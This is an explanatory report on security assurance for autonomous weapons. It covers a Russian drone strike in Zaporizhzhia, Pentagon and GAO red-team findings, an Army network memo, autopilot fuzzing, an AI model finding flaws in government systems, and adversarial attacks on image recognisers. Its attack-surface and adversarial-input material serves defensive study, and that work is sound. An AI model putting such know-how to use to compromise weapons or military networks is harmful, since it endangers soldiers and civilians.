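# Zero-day vulnerabilities in autonomous weapons and the problem of security assurance

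## Zero-days and the parts of an autonomous weapon

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that the people able to fix it do not know about, so no fix exists when someone first uses it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons run on ordinary software, and many also use learned models, which are programs, such as image recognisers, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Either can contain a flaw that the maker has missed and an enemy can use. The problem of security assurance is how anyone could have good reason to believe that a weapon will resist an enemy who tries to use such flaws.

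The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drawing up an instrument, but News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. By then, a Russian drone that apparently selected its own target had killed three civilians in Ukraine, and Ukrainian specialists had read the software of such drones from recovered computers.

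### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. Many programming errors are not vulnerabilities, because nobody can gain anything from them. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and is often a small program. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker has had zero days to patch. People also use the word loosely for the exploit and the attack.

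A hypothetical drone has a program that reads map files. The program copies each map into a fixed-size block of memory and relies on the length that the file declares. Every genuine map declares its length correctly, so the drone passes its tests and goes into production. Every drone produced then has the vulnerability, and nobody knows about it.

Some years later an outsider notices that a file with a false length overwrites the neighbouring memory. At first this only crashes the program. Turning the crash into an exploit takes more work, because the outsider has to make the drone run instructions they choose. After that, the outsider can use the flaw and the maker still cannot fix it. The only trace of the first use may be a lost aircraft, which the owner could easily blame on bad weather or a bad battery.

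A flaw stops being a zero-day when the maker learns of it, whether from its own testers, a researcher's report or someone who has examined an attack. The maker then writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and sends it out. Every copy without the patch remains vulnerable. Publishing a patch can raise the risk for a while, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find what changed. A drone in a crate or already at the front could go unpatched for a long time.

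Stuxnet, the computer worm that physically damaged Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, used four zero-days. Most attacks on computers, though, probably rely on known vulnerabilities that owners have left unpatched, and there is no obvious reason why attacks on weapons would differ.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports the ICRC's explanation that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

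The American wording is close to this. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, came out in November 2012 and defined an autonomous weapon as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The 2023 version dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the meaning changed little. The directive also requires those who develop and field such weapons to review and test them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

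The American definition differs from the ICRC's by one word, "can". It classifies a weapon by what it can do rather than what it does, so a drone with a self-targeting mode would seem to count even while an operator keeps that mode switched off. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of any agreed meaning as a serious gap while the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

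Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use it, and that many military drones are not autonomous at all. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, picks the target and orders the strike, while the software only keeps the aircraft flying.

A drone that can lock on to a target is harder to classify. An operator finds and designates the target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds of the attack, even if jamming has cut the radio. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times reports that both sides in Ukraine now use it routinely. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off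 the controls. A person had chosen the vehicle, so the drone was not an autonomous weapon under either definition.

A weapon can still count as autonomous under the directive when a human supervises it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system would meet the directive's definition if it could strike while the human only watched. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

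### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and none transmitted radio signals. On the approach, the drone's software selected the object to attack, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone did not clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Three of them died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

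This account comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August 2026, which the Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarise. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Their computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial board that hobbyists can buy, with versions from $249. Its storage was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed the drone's targets.

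Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. But Ukraine's former defence minister told the same newspaper that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

Nvidia itself identified the boards from photographs, so there is little doubt about the hardware. The claims about what the storage held depend on Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined it, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The accounts also differ on where the computers came from. The Hindustan Times reports that they were in two of the drones from the raid, Tom's Hardware adds intact test drones, and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds debris from other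 strikes in the region. If the best evidence came from another drone of the same type, the conclusion about this one is partly inferred from their similarity, though the missing antennas and the radio silence also support it.

On the ICRC's test, the drone is an autonomous weapon even if people chose the petrol station as the target and left only the aim point to software. A petrol station holds tanks, pumps, vehicles and customers, and the operators had no say in which of these the drone would head for. It was still less free-ranging than a drone sent to search a whole district.

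### The parts, and what an opponent can reach

To exploit a flaw, an opponent must get something into the weapon, such as light, a radio signal, a file or a component. These inputs differ from part to part.

Sensors are the most exposed part of an autonomous weapon because they take in signals from outside. They include cameras, thermal imagers, satellite-navigation receivers and motion sensors. An opponent can set up decoys, dazzle a camera or broadcast false satellite signals without touching the weapon. Much of this is ordinary deception and doesn't depend on a programming error. A software flaw is involved when an unusual reading causes the program that processes it to misbehave.

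The learned recognition model takes each camera image and returns labels with scores, such as "fuel tank, 0.93". According to International Business Times, developers typically train such models on thousands of images to recognise categories like "military truck" or "person". An opponent can attack the model by showing the camera objects whose appearance produces a wrong label (adversarial inputs), or by replacing the file that stores the model. That file is a long list of numbers with no readable rules for identifying particular objects, so someone inspecting it by eye is unlikely to spot an alteration.

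Navigation used to depend heavily on satellites. Ukrainian jamming disrupted satellite navigation, and Ukrainian intelligence believes this is why the V2U, another Russian attack drone, compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. False satellite signals don't affect a drone that navigates this way. To mislead it, an opponent would have to change how the ground looks or tamper with the photographs before launch. Navigation errors matter more in an autonomous weapon than in a piloted one, because its target recognition keeps working even when the weapon is in the wrong place. A drone that strays over a suburb can still find something there that resembles a fuel tank.

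Decision logic combines these outputs. It contains the minimum score for an attack, the area where attacks are allowed, the order of preference among targets and the conditions for aborting. It may be the shortest program on board and the easiest to check, but changing one number in it can change who is killed. Attackers usually reach it through the mission file loaded before take-off.

Flight control makes adjustments many times a second to keep the aircraft stable. An opponent can rarely reach it directly, but if it executes every command from the main computer, whoever takes over that computer also controls the aircraft.

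If the weapon has a radio link, anyone with a transmitter in range can send signals to it. An opponent can jam the link, forge commands, or record and resend genuine ones. The worst case is a flaw in the code that first unpacks incoming messages, because that code has to run before the drone can check who sent them. In a mesh network, nearby drones relay each other's signals, so a message from one drone becomes input to the next. The Hindustan Times reports that Russia began using such networks in 2025.

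A ground station prepares the missions. It is often a fairly ordinary computer with the usual weaknesses, and it exchanges files with every weapon it prepares.

The update path carries new software, including patches, to the weapon. Anyone who can send an update that the weapon accepts as genuine can rewrite most of the software on board, and can do the same across the whole fleet. Militaries are using this path more. One of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, the YFQ-44A, has switched mid-flight between autonomy programs from two companies, and new tactics can arrive as software updates with no change to the airframe.

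The training pipeline, where people collect and label images and then train and test the model, is the part furthest from the battlefield. An opponent who can tamper with the images can influence the model before the weapon exists. The pipeline also includes the programmers' tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. The rules treat code written by AI as unverified input, require human approval for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records should help someone trace tampering afterwards, though they do not prevent it.

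Much of this list did not apply to the Zaporizhzhia drone once it was in the air. It had no link, so an opponent could not jam it or forge commands, and could attack it only by changing the scene in front of its camera or by acting before launch. Without a link, its operators also could not call it back when it headed for an apartment building.

### What an enemy learns from a recovered weapon

Drones that miss, fail to explode or come down whole can be recovered intact enough to examine. The stored terrain images show how the drone navigates and where its makers expected it to fly. The target list shows what to guard or disguise. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware does not link the sheeting to the recovered code, and anyone who had seen the attacks might have thought of it, but defenders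 with a readable target list would not have to guess what to protect.

The software is probably more valuable than the data. Somebody who holds a copy can buy the same board, run the program on a bench and try thousands of disguises against it without waiting for another raid. They can also take their time searching the code for vulnerabilities without the drone's maker knowing. It is not publicly known whether Ukrainian specialists found any such flaw. Tom's Hardware counts four families of Russian weapons in which Ukrainian investigators or officials have reported the Jetson Orin, so a flaw in the board's system software might affect far more than one type of drone.

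The missing encryption was a weakness but hardly a zero-day, because the drone's builders could have known that their storage was readable. They either did not care or did not think encryption was worth the trouble. It would have given them limited protection anyway. A drone with no link has to unlock its own storage in flight, so it must carry the key, and a laboratory with enough time may extract it. Designers can delay extraction by storing the key in a protected chip.

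A drone that its maker has protected well would give inspectors much less evidence of how it works. From a distance, a drone that picks its own target can look exactly like one that only holds a lock. The Hindustan Times observes that an agreement allowing one kind and banning the other would need evidence like that from the Zaporizhzhia module, probably recovered from wreckage after a strike.

### Safety, reliability, security and assurance

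The 2012 directive listed human error, malfunctions, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch found the list repeated in 2023. Grouping them is reasonable in a policy meant to prevent unintended attacks, because such attacks kill people whatever the cause, but the remedies differ.

Safety concerns accidental harm, including harm from a system that works exactly as its designers specified. Reliability concerns chance failure, such as a worn connector or a dead sensor, and engineers express reliability as a probability over a stated period of use. Security concerns failure that an opponent causes on purpose. The Zaporizhzhia drone failed to clear a building. Its designers may never have allowed for one of that height, a sensor may have failed, or someone may have interfered with the drone. The hole in the wall would look much the same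 in each case. Neither the Hindustan Times nor Tom's Hardware reports any interference.

Probabilities work well for the first two and badly for security. Suppose a recognition model mislabels one scene in 10,000. If scenes turn up at random, a commander can plan around that rate. But an opponent who discovers which scene it is can paint it on every roof in the city, and the rate then no longer predicts how often the model will fail. Measures that help with one kind of failure may also not help with another, or may make it worse. A second, identical computer protects against a burnt-out chip but contains the same programming errors as the first. A radio link for calling off an attack makes accidents less likely but gives the enemy another target.

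Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system resists attack to a stated degree. It differs from security because a weapon might be secure without anyone having grounds to say so. The stated degree has to specify an opponent and what that opponent has access to. Resisting a laboratory that has spent a year with a captured drone is a much stronger claim than resisting a soldier with a jammer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) sets the aim of assuring that AI systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". A tester can check each of these properties only after an opponent has been specified. A list of known vulnerabilities, all patched, is evidence only about those vulnerabilities, and by definition it omits zero-days.

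## Undiscovered flaws in weapon software

Nobody has published a count of the exploitable flaws in any country's weapons. The best public evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon has for years used red teams (testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf) to break into its weapons before they enter service. It publishes summaries of the results and classifies the details. Very little of this evidence concerns weapons that select their own targets, but it is still relevant to them because most of their software is of the same kinds as in other weapons.

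### The test director's reviews

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether a new weapon works in conditions close to combat. These operational tests come after engineers have run technical tests during development. In fiscal 2013 the office found 400 vulnerabilities across 33 systems, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Engineers could have found about 90 percent of them in the earlier tests.

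The next year's results were similar. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, a chapter of the annual report that director Michael Gilmore released in January 2015, covers tests of 21 systems and reports critical vulnerabilities in most of the programmes that underwent operational testing. *Nearly every U.S. arms program found vulnerable to cyber attacks* (Shalal, 2015) reports that nearly every programme had "significant" vulnerabilities, including misconfigured, unpatched and outdated software. These findings can both be true if some programmes had only the less serious "significant" vulnerabilities and no critical ones. The number of systems is less clear, since C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015) gives it as more than 40.

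Gilmore's office revised its test procedure in August 2014 and divided it into two stages. In the first, testers look for vulnerabilities with the programme manager's cooperation, and the programme gets a chance to fix them. In the second, they act as an enemy and attack a military unit while it tries to carry out its mission with the system. The second stage should therefore show which flaws remain after the repairs and how much they matter in combat.

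In 2014, testers playing the enemy imitated attackers of beginner or intermediate skill and still showed that many military missions were at risk. In exercises on military networks, they got in mainly through vulnerable web services and deceptive emails, then used stolen passwords to spread. These results are weak evidence about the code on board a missile, which doesn't receive email in flight. They are more relevant to a weapon's ground station, which may be connected to such a network.

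In the Turbo Challenge 14 exercise, staff at US Transportation Command kept an intermediate-level attacker from disrupting their missions. They enforced strong passwords, secured public-facing servers and used automated scripts to review their logs. DOT&E described this as one of the few times a command had quickly detected and stopped such an attack. Across the year's assessments, compliance with network security standards exceeded 85 percent, but attackers still generally got in. The office concluded that a dedicated attacker would probably succeed unless compliance was close to 100 percent, because a single weak password can let an attacker in.

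The 2014 tests also included the Aegis combat system, which defends warships and can be set by a crew to fire at incoming missiles automatically. It is therefore one of the few systems in the public record that can engage targets without a separate human order for each. A Navy red team and three Navy test facilities studied its vulnerabilities. Their work gave the programme information on the scope and duration of a cyber attack's effects, but the office did not publish it. Federal News Network noted that the unclassified report tends not to describe specific weaknesses in specific systems, so an outsider cannot tell whether the testers could have affected what Aegis fired at or had only slowed down a display.

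Some parts of a weapon were also hard to test. In fiscal 2017 DOT&E monitored operational tests with a cybersecurity phase for 30 programmes, but it was still researching how to test programmable controllers and data buses that do not use internet protocols. A data bus is the shared connection over which a vehicle's components exchange messages. A flaw in such a controller or bus would have been more likely to go unnoticed than one in a web server, for which testers had plenty of tools.

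### What the congressional auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed several years of these test reports. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covers selected weapons that the Pentagon's testers had attacked between 2012 and 2017. GAO also interviewed the testers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine weapons programmes, but did no hacking itself. Nearly all the major programmes that had gone through operational testing had vulnerabilities that could compromise their missions.

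In one test, a two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software with default passwords still in place, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time, and another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

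One test official reasonably objected that such times are a poor measure of security. A determined enemy can spend months or years on a break-in, so it hardly matters whether cracking a password takes nine seconds or three days. The times are better evidence of how little skill the attack required. Scanning a system is a basic step that most attackers would take, and in some cases it caused parts of the system to shut down. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

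Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. Insiders have an account and physical access, while near-siders, as the Pentagon calls them, have only physical access. Examples of near-siders are a visitor touring a warship and an enemy who has recovered a drone.

The operators often noticed nothing. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. A third team rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack that disables it, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Elsewhere, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs.

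When operators did notice an intrusion, they could not always do much about it. Some tried to block the testers, but the testers easily got around this. In another test, the operators needed outside help to restore their weapon. These operators had screens, alarms and logs, whereas a drone flying without a radio link has no operator to notice an intrusion.

Program offices already knew about some of the flaws that testers exploited. An earlier assessment of one weapon had identified 20 vulnerabilities, and the program had corrected only one of them by the next test, when testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being implemented. On another weapon, testers exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

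None of those flaws was a zero-day by then, because the people able to fix them had a list of them. Default passwords and unencrypted messages are fairly ordinary negligence, and the testers rarely needed anything more obscure, so the GAO's findings contain almost no direct evidence about how many undiscovered flaws a weapon has. The findings do make it hard to believe that the number is small, because a programme that leaves a default password in place has probably not examined its message-handling code line by line.

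The tests could have missed many more flaws. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in rather than trying to list them all. They mostly imitated unskilled or moderately skilled attackers. They did not look for counterfeit parts and generally did not test industrial control systems, which a warship may use to run its engines. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the Pentagon knew about were likely a fraction of the total.

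Many programme officials disagreed and told the auditors that their systems were secure, including some that had never been tested, citing the security controls they had installed. Others thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and the NSA replied that the extra information compensates for real enemies having no deadline and fewer limits on funding. This reply seems stronger for a drone than for a warship, because an enemy who recovers a drone gets that information too.

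The 2018 findings are limited because each describes a weapon on the date of its test, and a programme may have fixed the flaws before the weapon entered service. The GAO also withheld the weapons' names and deliberately kept some examples vague, so outsiders cannot check whether the two-person team took over a missile or a logistics system, or whether any of the weapons could select targets for itself.

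### Contracts without security requirements

For a long time, the Pentagon's main process for setting weapon requirements did not make cybersecurity mandatory, and test officials told GAO that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of weapons whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. Newer weapons can become vulnerable too when they connect to these older ones.

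In its follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), GAO found that the programmes it selected for review had carried out or planned more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. But contractors only have to deliver what their contracts specify, and some contracts still had no security requirements when the Pentagon signed them, while the requirements added later were vague.

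The auditors had looked at five programmes: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. According to Defense Daily, three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded, and none of the five included criteria for deciding whether the product met such requirements. Five programmes are too few to generalise from, but without such criteria the government would have trouble refusing an insecure weapon, however good its testers were. A buyer of autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty and would also have to specify what a recognition model must resist.

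### The Army's battlefield network

A more recent case involves software from companies that also make autonomous systems. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield network, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said the prototype worked in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

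*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) describes an internal security memo about the system's prototype, signed on 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising it. According to the memo, any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," Chiulli wrote. Chiulli judged an enemy likely enough to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk".

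The platform also ran third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still required assessment, which probably means that a scanning program had flagged them and nobody had yet checked which were real. Chiulli partly blamed haste. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

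Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which doesn't contradict the memo's findings on the other companies' applications. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, first said in a statement that the memo was part of a process of "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". He then told Stone that the vendors had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

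The quick repairs are plausible, since missing logs and loose access rules are usually configuration problems, and a prototype is the right place to find them. But all three replies came from parties with an interest in the programme, and the Army has not published a later assessment for outsiders to compare with the memo. In June 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery and that Anduril would lead work on its common data layer.

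By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and soldiers used it for drone operations, planning and electronic warfare. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army leaders said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded vendors who could not meet the requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's account of a prototype hosting applications the Army had never assessed, unless the leaders were describing only the period after the memo.

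An intruder could do harm through NGC2 because drone crews and gunners act on the information it carries, although it is not a weapon and public accounts do not describe it selecting targets. If a future drone takes its permitted attack area from a network like this, someone with "persistent undetectable access" might be able to change that area without access to the drone itself.

### Fuzzing an autopilot

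Red teams with only a few weeks and a locked-down weapon leave most of its code unexamined. Fuzzing automates the search for flaws with a program called a fuzzer, which feeds another program enormous numbers of malformed or unusual inputs and monitors it for failures.

A fuzzer could find the flaw in the hypothetical drone whose map reader uses the length stated in each file without checking it. The fuzzer would start with a genuine map, change a few bytes, load the result and repeat this, possibly thousands of times a second. Eventually it would change the stated length, and the reader would crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new code and alter those further, which can get them past early checks that would reject purely random data.

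Researchers can fuzz drone software without a military drone. ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilots, programs that keep an aircraft stable and fly it along a route. Anyone can download either one and run it on a simulated aircraft. Hobbyists and companies use them, and ArduPilot has also flown on Ukrainian military drones. Academic researchers have fuzzed both and reported bugs to the developers.

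An autopilot is harder to fuzz than a map reader because it can fail while its software keeps running, for example by flying the aircraft into a hill. The fuzzer therefore needs a way to judge the flight. It can compare the simulated aircraft's path with the expected one, or check the flight against rules from the manual, such as one requiring an aircraft that loses its radio link to return home or land. The fuzzer then looks for inputs that make the aircraft break a rule.

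The inputs are also more varied. Besides messages, they include conditions like wind and the autopilot's many adjustable settings, such as how sharply it corrects a tilt. A setting may be harmless in calm air but make the aircraft swing out of control in a gust. In that case, the flaw might be that the developers allowed too wide a range of values, rather than a faulty line of code. A test flight on a calm day would not have revealed it.

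A fuzzer's raw count of failures usually overstates the number of bugs it has found. A hundred different inputs may trigger the same bug, and some failures come from the simulator rather than the autopilot. Developers may also reply that a behaviour is intentional, or that no sensible operator would choose those settings. Bugs that the developers have confirmed are better evidence, but even these may not be vulnerabilities. To exploit a dangerous setting, for example, an attacker first needs a way to change it, perhaps through an unprotected radio link or a tampered mission file.

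Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, can miss flaws that those inputs don't trigger, so finding none doesn't prove the software is free of them. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but so far mostly in small programs. Fuzzing costs much less, but an enemy with a copy of the software can use it just as easily.

### AI systems that find flaws

A fuzzer can test a program without understanding it, whereas large language models can read the source code, suggest where a programmer has forgotten a check, write an input to test the idea and try again if it fails. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, encouraged this use of language models with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. The entrants built systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help.

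Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has attracted the most attention since. Anthropic has tightly limited access to its Mythos models because it fears what attackers could do with them. Through Project Glasswing, it lets selected organisations use them to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical software first.

In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press (AP) that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. KIRO 7 carries the AP report under the title *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

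Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The weaker claim comes from an official who would not be named. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* repeats both claims but adds no independent confirmation.

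Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone who finds the flaw in the map reader can at first only crash the program, and still has to build an exploit and get the file on board. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so an attacker may first need a way in, and must then avoid any active defences. A model that finds a flaw in an hour may take much longer to complete the other steps, or may fail at them.

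KIRO 7 does not report whether the model had the systems' source code or was already inside their networks when it started, and either would have made its task easier. It also does not mention weapons among the systems. The test is good evidence that sensitive government software contained flaws that a machine could find quickly. Extending that finding to drones or missiles requires inference, but the record of the Pentagon's own testers gives little reason to expect weapon software to have fewer flaws.

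Mythos may not be exceptional. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for all its customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. Their claim calls for some caution because they wanted access to the models. If they are right, withholding one company's model won't stop a capable enemy from searching weapon software in the same way. A government that keeps a flaw secret would then have less reason to expect that nobody else will find it.

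The order also showed that defenders can lose a tool like this at short notice. According to The Standard, the New York Times reported on the day of the Associated Press report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the dispute.

Official auditors are more cautious about the technology. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that generative AI can detect vulnerabilities in source code, but that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good such systems are at attack or defence. A programme manager who runs one on a weapon's software and gets a clean result has no agreed way to decide how far to trust it. The assessment covers computer systems in general, not weapons specifically.

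Access to source code gives the defender some advantage. A weapon's maker has the source code, while an enemy who captures a drone usually has only the machine code that the processor runs, which is harder to interpret. The advantage disappears for any of the drone's software that comes from an open-source autopilot, because the enemy can download the same source code.

The owner also has to fix the flaws the AI finds, and fixing weapon software is slow. Officials from one programme told GAO in its 2018 review that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. Careful testing is warranted because a faulty patch can bring down an aircraft. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations, so they operate with known flaws until then.

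## Inputs that make a learned model fail

Fuzzers and red teams mostly look for mistakes that people made in writing or setting up software. A learned model can fail even without such a mistake. Its programmers write a training procedure, which runs the model on thousands of labelled images and adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels match those supplied. Training controls how the model behaves on images like those in the training set, but its behaviour on very different images is largely a by-product. An opponent can search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that make the model fail.

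### Small changes that add up

The standard definition treats the model as a function, f, which takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label, f(x). An attacker adds a change, δ (delta), to get a new input, x + δ. The attack succeeds if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The bars around δ stand for its size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The second condition is that the label changes. Researchers usually set ε low enough that a person would see the same object in both images, so a label that was right for the first should still be right for the second.

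A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 numbers, and the attacker's change, δ, is a list of the same length. One common measure of the size of δ is the largest change to any single number. If the limit, ε, is 0.03, the attacker may alter every number in the image by up to 0.03, which is hard to see. Another common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a larger change to a few pixels if the others stay the same.

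Small changes to many numbers can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image a truck if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a truck gets a total of 0.5. Random noise that moves each number up or down by 0.03 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all of them lower the total. They then lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92, which brings it below zero, so the model no longer labels the image a truck.

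Real recognition models are more complicated than a simple sum, but many behave somewhat like one when the changes to the input are small. Testers could add random noise to the truck photograph for years without finding the pattern that defeats the model.

These failures also arise partly because training strengthens any pattern in the weights that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, such as the kind of ground on which tanks usually stand in the photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) trace these weaknesses to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before the model is finished. A programmer could fix the hypothetical drone's map reader by adding a length check, but fixing a model may require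 retraining it, which can be expensive and can make it less accurate on ordinary images, and sometimes no fix is feasible.

The limit on δ suits an attacker who can edit image files. Someone on the ground can't make a tiny change to every pixel that a drone's camera records, but they can make a very large change to one part of the scene. They don't need to hide it if nobody is watching the video. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites earlier researchers who pointed out that real attackers may go beyond the standard limit. Certified robustness is a proof that no change smaller than ε alters a given label, so it covers only some of an enemy's options.

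### Attacking a model without a copy of it

The attacker in the truck example knew the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can train a substitute model, design an input that defeats it, and try that input on the real model. If the input defeats the real model too, researchers say the attack transfers. Attacks often transfer, probably because models trained for the same task on similar images rely on similar patterns.

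RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, tested how much an attacker gains from knowing more about a model (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers trained a small image recogniser that labelled 73 percent of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would get about 10 percent. They then attacked it using five different levels of knowledge about it.

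| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew neither made the model almost useless. When the team blurred that attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that results would vary between models, and that they had tested a simple model on tiny images. They still advised the Pentagon to keep its weights and training data secret, because attackers have to work harder for each piece they lack. An enemy who recovers a drone with unencrypted storage, such as the type that hit Zaporizhzhia, may start with everything in the first row.

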